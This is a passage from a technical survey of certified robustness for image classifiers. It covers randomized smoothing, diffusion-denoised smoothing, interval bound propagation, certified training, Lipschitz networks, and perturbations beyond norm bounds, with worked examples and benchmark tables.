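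4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), using the bound as pA. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the top class in the first count may have won partly by luck, and reusing those copies would bias the bound upwards.

Suppose the classifier labels 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". The observed share is 99.3%, but the lower bound is about 99.0%, so at σ = 0.5 the algorithm certifies a radius of 1.16 instead of 1.23.

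The algorithm sets pB to 1 − pA, as if all the other outputs were a single class. The resulting radius is still valid but can be much smaller than the one the full formula gives. If f outputs "cat" 60% of the time and no other class more than 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, while the simplified one gives 0.13.

For each picture, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the algorithm returns a radius that is too large. *LipNeXt*, a 2026 paper on a competing method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even this small error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker, because when all the samples agree, cutting the chance of error from 0.1% to 0.01% takes only a third more samples for the same radius.

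The larger burden is having to classify so many noisy copies of each picture. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. Predicting a class without certifying a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also force abstentions by making changes slightly smaller than the certified radius that bring the vote close to a tie.

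### How samples limit the radius

The radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1, but a finite sample can never show that pA equals 1. Even if all n noisy copies get the same answer, the lower bound on pA is only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. This caps the radius, as shown here for α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
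|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the certified radius than the one before. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million noisy copies of every picture, so in practice a larger radius requires more noise.

More noise makes pictures harder to classify, which lowers pA. Ordinary networks do badly on noisy pictures because they are not trained on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on pictures with the same amount of noise. On 500 ImageNet pictures, they certified 49% at a radius of 0.5 using σ = 0.25, with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, the best choice was σ = 1.0, which certified 12%, with 44% clean accuracy.

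### Denoising before classification

Training on noisy pictures requires a new network for each noise level and prevents the use of the most accurate existing classifiers. Denoised smoothing avoids both problems by removing the noise before classification. The theorem holds for any f, so f can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. The first version, in 2020, used specially trained denoisers and certified only 33% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5.

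Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. These models learn to recover a picture from √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, so the researchers chose the point in the model's noise schedule where

σ² = (1 − α)/α

They then multiplied the noisy image by √α, denoised it in a single step and classified the result. DiffPure has similar components but provides no certificate.

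The system used an off-the-shelf classifier that had 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. With σ = 0.25, it certified 71.1% of 1,000 pictures at a radius of 0.5, while the best earlier method certified 57%. Clean accuracy was 82.8%, far above the 67% achieved in 2019. With 10,000 samples, the system cannot certify any radius above 0.80 at this noise level, so certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was zero. Raising σ to 0.5 increased that to 54.3% but lowered clean accuracy to 77.1%.

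Part of the gain came from training the diffusion model on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate on images cleaned by a denoiser trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% accurate when the denoiser was trained on the full range. The off-the-shelf classifiers had also been trained on extra data, but this was not essential. A WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Fine-tuning it on denoised images raised this to 63.8%, slightly above the 63.0% of a vision transformer with extra pretraining.

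Diffusion models normally remove noise in many steps, adding a little new noise after each one. This produces sharper pictures, but the new noise destroys information about the original, which the model replaces with invented detail. Removing the noise in a single step gives a blurrier picture that is more faithful to the original and easier to classify. It is also much faster, which matters when the system has to denoise thousands of copies. Carlini and colleagues found that a multi-step method without new noise was more accurate than a single step, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

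Heavy noise remains a problem because the denoiser may restore the wrong object. At a radius of 3.0, the system certified 13.1% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 23.4% for an earlier method without a denoiser. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) smoothed the classifier a second time around each denoised picture, so small differences between the denoised copies mattered less. They reported certifying 53.0% of pictures at a radius of 1.5, up from 36.0% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

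Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes. The denoised picture equals

x + σ · (actual noise − estimated noise)

so any error in estimating the noise stays in the picture. During training, they adjusted the random noise in the direction that raised the classifier's loss after denoising, much as PGD would, and trained the classifier on the result. On ImageNet, they certified 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 56% at 1.5. The 2022 method with fine-tuning on random noise scored 68% and 49% in their comparison. They certified only 100 pictures, so these gaps amount to six or seven pictures, and the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

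### Choosing the noise for each picture

The best noise level, σ, varies from picture to picture, but choosing it separately for each one breaks the proof. The proof assumes the same noise before and after the attack, and an attacker might change the picture so that the system picks a different σ.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that σ only has to stay constant within the certified region. Their system, presented at ICLR 2026, uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ from a set of noise levels, such as 0.5 and 1.0. Like any smoothed classifier, it has a radius within which its answer cannot change. The main classifier then uses the chosen σ and has its own radius, and the system certifies the smaller of the two. If the choice of σ is certified up to 0.9 and the class up to 1.3, the final radius is 0.9. Each stage is allowed a 0.05% chance of error,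 so the total is still at most 0.1%. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs by computer in the proof language Lean.

The training labels for the network that chooses σ are based on the radius of each training picture, measured at every noise level. Some wrong choices reduce the radius far more than others. If the radii at three levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, only the second level is useful, but if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, any of the three is acceptable. The labels therefore give more weight to levels with larger radii instead of marking one level as correct and the rest as wrong.

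The table shows their ImageNet results as the percentage of pictures certified at each radius. Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise, tries several noise levels and keeps the largest one that certifies the picture.

| System | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
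| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Dual Randomized Smoothing has a certified accuracy 3 to 7 points higher than Multiscale at radii up to 1.5, but 8 points lower at 2.0. At each radius, a system with a fixed σ does better (σ = 0.5 up to 1.5, and σ = 1.0 at 2.0), even without the fine-tuning that the dual system received. The advantage of the dual approach is that one system does fairly well across the whole range. On CIFAR-10, it took 22.6 seconds to certify each picture, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

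### Replacing the samples with one evaluation

Ordinary smoothing repeats the sampling for every new picture. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the sampling. For each training picture, they ran the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies and recorded the share it assigned to each class. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier and learns to predict these shares from the picture without noise.

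The surrogate may overestimate the top class's share, which would make the radius too large. To correct for this, the researchers compare its predictions with sampled lower bounds on a separate set of pictures and choose a correction large enough to cover most of the overestimates. They subtract this correction from every later prediction. If the surrogate predicts 0.95 and the correction is 0.05, the system uses 0.90 as pA, which gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25. The system needs one evaluation for each new picture instead of 10,000.

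On CIFAR-10, RRISE certified 70.26% of pictures at some radius above zero, compared with 70.88% for sampling. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 27.43% and 27.98%. Park and colleagues did not test full ImageNet. Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so RRISE saved computation overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 pictures. Compared with methods that stop sampling early on easy pictures, it saved computation only after about 200,000 pictures on CIFAR-10.

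The main comparison allowed a 25% chance of error for both RRISE and sampling, far above the usual 0.1%. RRISE's guarantee also assumes that new pictures resemble the ones used to set the correction, which is a serious weakness because an attacker can choose unusual pictures. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, but the system returns the answer of the surrogate, which is an ordinary network. An attacker might change that answer with a small alteration that would not affect the smoothed classifier. Sampling avoids this problem because it draws new noise for every picture, including altered ones. RRISE is therefore better suited to estimating robustness on ordinary pictures than to defending a system under attack.

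*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the sampling in another way. It treats the network as linear near each picture and calculates how the noise spreads through the network. Certification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was nearly ten times faster than with ordinary smoothing. This is a smaller speedup than RRISE's, but the method needs no surrogate.

### What the radius means for each pixel

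All these radii limit the ℓ2 length of a change, while the usual ImageNet attack has an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. For an input with d values, the two norms are related by

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of about 0.33/255 to every value. Stored pictures usually have whole-number brightness values, so an attacker who changes every value by even a single step exceeds this bound. The guarantee does still cover changing about 16,000 of the values, or 11%, by one step each.

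Conversely, changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet results above. Certifying that length with pA = 0.99 would require a σ of about 2.6, so the typical noise would be more than twice the full brightness range. Certified accuracy of 71.1% at ℓ2 0.5 therefore cannot be compared with AdvXL's 71.0% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255. The 71.1% is proven, but it covers much smaller changes when the attacker can alter every pixel.

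The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers 2.3/255 per value.

### Whether other noise would do better

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. This worked for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 2.0, uniform noise certified 43.7% of pictures, compared with 17.0% for the better of two methods with Laplace noise. For ℓ∞, several results from 2020 suggest that little improvement is possible.

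*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) studies every noise distribution that would give an ℓ∞ guarantee for all possible base classifiers. Such noise must look almost the same after any permitted change, or some base classifier could detect the difference and change its answer. An ℓ∞ bound of ε permits changes with an ℓ2 length of ε√d, in many directions at right angles to one another. Masking all of these changes requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to d for nearly every pixel value. The paper concludes that Gaussian noise, with the radius divided by √d, is almost the best choice.

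In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each value. Some alternatives are worse, such as noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball, for which the largest ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d instead of 1/√d.

A related limit applies to ℓ2 guarantees, but for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ it stays at about 5σ whatever the size of the picture. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which describes a different method from the 2025 one, cites an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius that contains a factor of 5/√d and a term for the length of the noise. That length grows with √d when σ is fixed, so the two effects cancel.

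Larger pictures may also tolerate more noise. A 224 × 224 picture has 16 times as many pixels as a 56 × 56 one. Shrinking it to that size by averaging each 4 × 4 block cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. If the small version is enough to recognise the object, a classifier could cope with four times as much noise on the large one. The ℓ2 radius would then be four times larger, and the guarantee per pixel would not shrink. This agrees with the theorem of Blum and colleagues, since a fourfold σ means a sixteenfold variance. So far, real classifiers cannot cope with that much noise. The system of Carlini and colleagues already fell to 60.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 1.0.

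The theorems leave room for improvement. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves its limit only for methods that use just the probability of the correct class under noise. A method that collected more information about the base classifier certified larger radii but was 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) suggests two ways forward, which are double sampling, to gather such extra information, and reducing the number of input dimensions.

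*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) reduces the image's effective number of dimensions with a mask. The system first uses a noisy copy of the image to predict which pixels matter. It then dims the others, which shrinks any changes an ℓ∞ attacker has made to them, so a second noisy copy needs less noise for the same guarantee. The paper's theorem accounts for the use of both copies.

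The mask helps most when the correct label depends on a small area of the image. In a test of whether the mouth in a face photo was slightly open, certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 (about 1/255) rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ImageNet, where objects often fill much of the picture, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.005 (about 1.3/255) rose only from 21.7% to 23.1%, and certification needed more computation.

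Smoothing has these limits because its guarantee must hold for every possible base classifier. Methods that use a particular network's weights can avoid these limits, but they must account for its internal structure.

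## Certification by bounding the network's output

A trained network performs a fixed series of calculations, so a program called a verifier can work out how far its scores could move under every permitted change at once. For an image x of class y, the quantity of interest is the smallest lead that the right class can have over any other class i:

min over permitted x′ of min over i ≠ y of ( f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) )

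If this minimum is above zero, no permitted change can alter the answer. Any lower bound above zero also proves this, so a verifier does not need the exact minimum.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest way to get such a bound. It calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, each of which applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the right class's lead over the only other class:

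lead = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.4

At the input (1, 0) the lead is 0.6. With an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 0.2, IBP works as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and so does x₁ + x₂.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The lead is at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2.

Since −0.2 is below zero, IBP cannot prove that the answer is safe, even though it is. Both hidden units stay positive, so x₂ cancels out and the lead equals 2x₁ − 1.4, which never falls below 0.2. The first unit reaches 0.6 only when x₂ is 0.2, and the second only when x₂ is −0.2. IBP treats the units as independent, so it combines these two values even though no single input can produce both.

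In a real network, IBP stores each layer's ranges as a list of midpoints c and half-widths r. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns them into

new midpoints = W·c + b,  new half-widths = |W|·r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes about twice as much computation as running the network normally, but the looseness builds up with every layer.

### Linear relaxations and branch and bound

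A linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs instead of by two numbers, so the bounds can account for inputs that neurons share. In the example, this method gives the exact minimum, 0.2, because both units are linear over the whole range.

The bound becomes loose again when a unit can be either on or off. If the lead is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 1.25 and ε is 0.6, then x₁ + x₂ can be anywhere from −0.2 to 2.2. The relaxation bounds the second ReLU from above with a straight line that rises from 0 to 2.2 over that range. The best lower bound on the lead from such lines is about −0.03, but the true minimum is 0.05.

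Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the second unit is zero and the lead is at least 1.25. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the second unit equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, and the lead is at least 1.25 − 2x₂, which is never below 0.05. The lead is positive in both cases, so one split completes the proof. A large network may have thousands of units that need splitting, and every split can double the number of cases.

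With enough time, branch and bound either proves that an answer is safe or finds an adversarial example. But verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so verifiers stop after a time limit and leave some images undecided. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent report on a yearly competition that compares the speed and scalability of verifiers.

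Verifiers can prove very little about networks that have had only adversarial training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested one such network with 73.26% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255. With up to ten minutes per image, a verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

### Training for provability

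Certified training makes networks easier to certify by including the bounds in the training loss. It minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound. The upper bound is computed from the smallest leads over the other classes that IBP allows the correct class. If it is below about 0.69 for an image, no allowed perturbation can change the network's answer.

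In the small network, suppose x₂ has weight w in the first hidden unit's sum and −w in the second's. The IBP bound at ε = 0.2 is then 0.2 − 0.4w. Certified training can reduce w from 1 to 0.4, which raises the bound from −0.2 to 0.04, enough to prove robustness, while the true minimum stays at 0.2. But the network then responds less to x₂, which it may need for classifying other inputs. Certified training can therefore reduce clean accuracy even where the network was already robust.

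Surprisingly, training with tighter relaxations usually gives worse results. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations. Tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise, and training with IBP produces networks on which IBP's bounds are fairly tight.

IBP training can also be unstable, so it usually starts with the ordinary loss and raises ε gradually from zero. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which made training more stable by using IBP for the inner layers and a linear relaxation for the output. RobustBench lists a CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.24% certified accuracy. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proofs covered almost every image that the network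 still classified correctly under attack.

Newer methods combine IBP with adversarial training. SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example instead of to all permitted changes. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses:

loss = α · IBP loss + (1 − α) · PGD loss

Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound any more, but this does not weaken the final certificates, because a verifier checks the trained network separately. Using branch and bound for that check can raise certified accuracy considerably. One MTL-IBP network had 51.35% certified accuracy at 2/255 with bounds that take less compute, and 63.24% with branch and bound.

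Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a new network to imitate the teacher's internal features, while AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains one to match the teacher's output probabilities.

### Slow progress at 8/255

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. The IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP results come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), in which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched for better training settings for existing methods.

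| Method | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

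At 8/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy, but only by 3.6 points over the CROWN-IBP network and half a point over retuned IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this bound has stalled. A better verifier would hardly help, since AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.69%, less than a point above its certified accuracy. AD-CERT's teacher, which has the same architecture, scored 73.55% on clean images and 41.99% under AutoAttack, so making the network provable lowered clean accuracy far more than robust accuracy.

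Even these scores may be too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using the test images, which they say is common in this field. When they instead set aside a fifth of the training images for this, the results were consistently worse at 2/255, though having fewer images to train on may explain part of the drop.

Verification is also slow. For the MTL-IBP networks selected at 2/255, it took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing which settings gave the best trade-offs.

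### Lipschitz networks

Instead of calculating bounds for each image, a designer can build a network whose output can change only slowly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting ℓ2 certificate:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

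If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the top two scores are 1.2 and 0.5, the predicted class cannot change within a radius of 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. The gap is divided by √2 because a perturbation can lower the top score while raising the second.

In the first small network above, the output is a difference between two scores, so the radius is the lead divided by L. The first layer stretches every change by √2, ReLU never stretches a change, and the last layer stretches it by at most another √2, so L is at most 2. The lead of 0.6 therefore gives a radius of 0.3, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary at x₁ = 0.7. The farthest inputs allowed by ε = 0.2 are 0.28 away, within this radius, so this method proves the answer that IBP could not.

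Multiplying the layers' constants gives a loose bound for ordinary deep networks. If each of 20 layers can double a change in some direction, the product is about a million, even if no change to the input is doubled by every layer. Designers therefore use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing any lengths. Early methods penalised departures from orthogonality, so the limit held only approximately. Later methods compute the weights with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as exp(θ − θᵀ) for any square matrix θ.

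A known constant is useful only if the leads are also large, so the training loss penalises any image whose lead is too small for the desired radius. The certificate shows only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer may still be wrong.

This approach does not work for standard transformers because their attention layers multiply parts of the input together, so no fixed constant limits how much they can amplify a change. Some researchers have built transformers with such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

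Orthogonal layers preserve ℓ2 lengths, so they suit ℓ2 bounds better than ℓ∞ ones. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proved that standard Lipschitz networks have inherent limits under ℓ∞ and introduced SortNet, which generalises an earlier network built from ℓ∞ distances. Each unit in the earlier network outputs the largest absolute difference between an input and its stored value, so changing every input by at most ε changes the unit's output by at most ε.

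In Melis and colleagues' comparison, SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.5 points more than AD-CERT, with slightly higher clean accuracy. It does much worse than AD-CERT at 2/255 (56.94%) and on Tiny ImageNet (18.18%). De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

### Results on ImageNet

*LipNeXt* scaled Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion weights. Its optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal as it updates them, which takes less computation than rebuilding them from a formula at every step. The network replaces convolutions with shifts that move some of the features to neighbouring positions. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution with wrapped image edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

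The table compares its ImageNet results with BRONet, a 2025 Lipschitz network, De Palma's CC-Dist, and the 2022 smoothing system of Carlini and colleagues.

| System | Bound | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist, on 64 × 64 pictures | ℓ∞ 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% |
| BRONet, with generated images | ℓ2 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | ℓ2 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ℓ2 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
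| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | ℓ2 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% |

LipNeXt used generated images on CIFAR-10, where its largest version reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42. It did not use them on ImageNet.

### Compared with smoothing

Bounds on a network's output hold with certainty, while a smoothing certificate usually has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. However, smoothing certifies more than twice as many ImageNet pictures as LipNeXt at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, so it gives the more useful guarantee at that radius unless the chance of error is unacceptable.

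Interval-based methods give ℓ∞ guarantees directly, but this is not always an advantage. On CIFAR-10, smoothing has certified 63.8% of pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which covers every change within ℓ∞ 2/255, and AD-CERT certified only slightly more at that bound, 65.08%. DiffSmooth certified 53.0% of full-size ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which covers changes of almost 1/255 per value, while CC-Dist certified only 14.12% of small ones. The direct approach is more clearly useful at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where smoothing would need much heavier noise to cover the same changes.

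The methods also differ in when they need the most computation. Smoothing can use an existing classifier, but certifying each picture takes thousands of evaluations. A Lipschitz network needs special training but then certifies a picture in a single evaluation, so a service could check every upload. If an uploaded picture's certified radius is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the network would have given the original picture the same label. Interval-trained networks also need special training. The best certified accuracies in the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet table depend on branch and bound as well, which can take minutes per picture.

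## Image changes outside the norm bound

All the robust accuracies and certificates so far apply to changes within a norm bound. The bound approximates a condition that nobody knows how to write as a formula: the altered picture still shows a person the same thing. Many harmless changes exceed the bound. Moving a black letter on white paper by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which is the largest possible ℓ∞ change, about 64 times the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the brightness range is a change about six times that bound. Small rotations and crops can also change many pixel values a great deal without changing what the picture shows, and anyone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can use them.

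### Changes within a bound that alter the meaning

The bound can also be too loose. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier should change its answer for the pineapple and keep it for the noise, but any ℓ2 bound either allows both changes or excludes both. A length of 19 is nearly ten times the ℓ2 bound of 2 often used on ImageNet, but replacing a smaller object would take a smaller change.

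If a model gives the same answer however an image is altered within a bound, it must be wrong whenever the alteration makes the image show something else. Researchers tested this on MNIST. They matched a handwritten digit with the most similar training digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within an ℓ∞ bound of 0.4. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

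One certified model was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change within a bound of 0.4. It gave 96% of the automatic examples their original label, but agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade examples. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that no change within the bound alters an image's correct label.

An undefended network agreed with the new label on 33% of the digits that people relabelled at a bound of 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at that bound never did. This comparison covers only about 20 digits, but all the robust models did worse than the undefended one, and training at larger bounds reduced agreement further. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but not enough to match the undefended network at large bounds.

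A bound of 0.4 is 102/255, far more than researchers allow on colour photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues found that at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, about 7% of the test images no longer clearly showed their labelled class. So at the usual bounds, changes that exceed the bound but leave the class clear are probably a bigger problem than changes within the bound that obscure it.

A better measure of similarity would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, a program could classify any picture by finding the nearest match among one labelled example of each class.

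### From one norm to another

Most robust ImageNet models were trained only against ℓ∞ changes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) also tested such models under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 bound of 2 and an ℓ1 bound of 75. The ℓ1 bound limits the total change, and 75 is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white. Changing every colour value by 4/255 gives a much larger total, about 2,360, but each value changes only slightly. The table also includes the largest AdvXL model, which Wang and colleagues trained only against ℓ∞ changes.

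| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 75.2% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| AdvXL, 1,013 million weights | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

In the newer networks, robustness to ℓ∞ changes carries over fairly well to ℓ2 changes but much less to ℓ1 changes. The ℓ∞ score is also a poor predictor of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores. ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, is more robust than the vision transformer ViT-B under ℓ∞ attack but clearly less robust under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

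Many networks begin by cutting the picture into separate patches. A small design change, called a convolutional stem, replaces this step with a few layers that shrink the picture gradually. In a smaller ConvNeXt with basic training, the stem raised ℓ∞ accuracy only from 37.1% to 37.6%. But it raised ℓ2 accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% and ℓ1 accuracy from 8.8% to 18.6%, and Singh and colleagues do not know why.

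Some of AdvXL's lead under ℓ2 and ℓ1 may come from image size, because a fixed bound in either norm allows less change per pixel on a larger image. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, running one ConvNeXt at 320 × 320 pixels instead of 224 × 224 raised its ℓ2 accuracy from 47.0% to 56.2% and its ℓ1 accuracy from 22.2% to 33.8%. AdvXL's largest models finished their training on 336 × 336 images, so the fairest comparison is with the ConvNeXt at 320 × 320, which AdvXL still leads by about 14 points under ℓ2 and 13 under ℓ1.

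### Fog, snow and warping

Real attackers do not have to keep their changes within a norm bound. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks that add fog, snowflakes or striped texture to a picture, alter its JPEG encoding, or warp it by moving pixels slightly. Each attack adjusts its effect to fool the model. The snow attack, for example, chooses the brightness and direction of the flakes. Random fog or snow of the same kind had little effect on the model.

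They tested adversarially trained networks on a hundred ImageNet classes, using these five attacks and an ℓ1 attack. For each attack, they scored a network's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy that training against that attack could achieve. An ordinary network's average score over the six attacks was 14.0%. ℓ∞ training at 4/255 raised this to 42.3%, still less than half of what training against each attack achieves.

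Training at larger ℓ∞ bounds made the network more specialised. Increasing the bound from 4/255 to 16/255 raised its score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered its average score against the six unseen attacks to 37.5. At 32/255, that average fell to 31.8. ℓ2 training gave a higher best average, 50.7, but that network's clean accuracy was 76.8%, about 10 points below the ordinary network's.

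It is much easier to make a model resist accidental changes than changes chosen by an attacker. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) report that a CIFAR-10 model trained against attacks bounded by several norms classified 75.5% of images correctly under common corruptions, a standard set of effects such as blur, noise and altered contrast, but only 26.1% under a set of attacks not used in its training. Testing a model with random blur or colour changes therefore gives little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who can choose the change.

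### Training against several kinds of change

A defender can train against more than one kind of change, but a model may need to rely on different features to resist each kind. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using the artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones.

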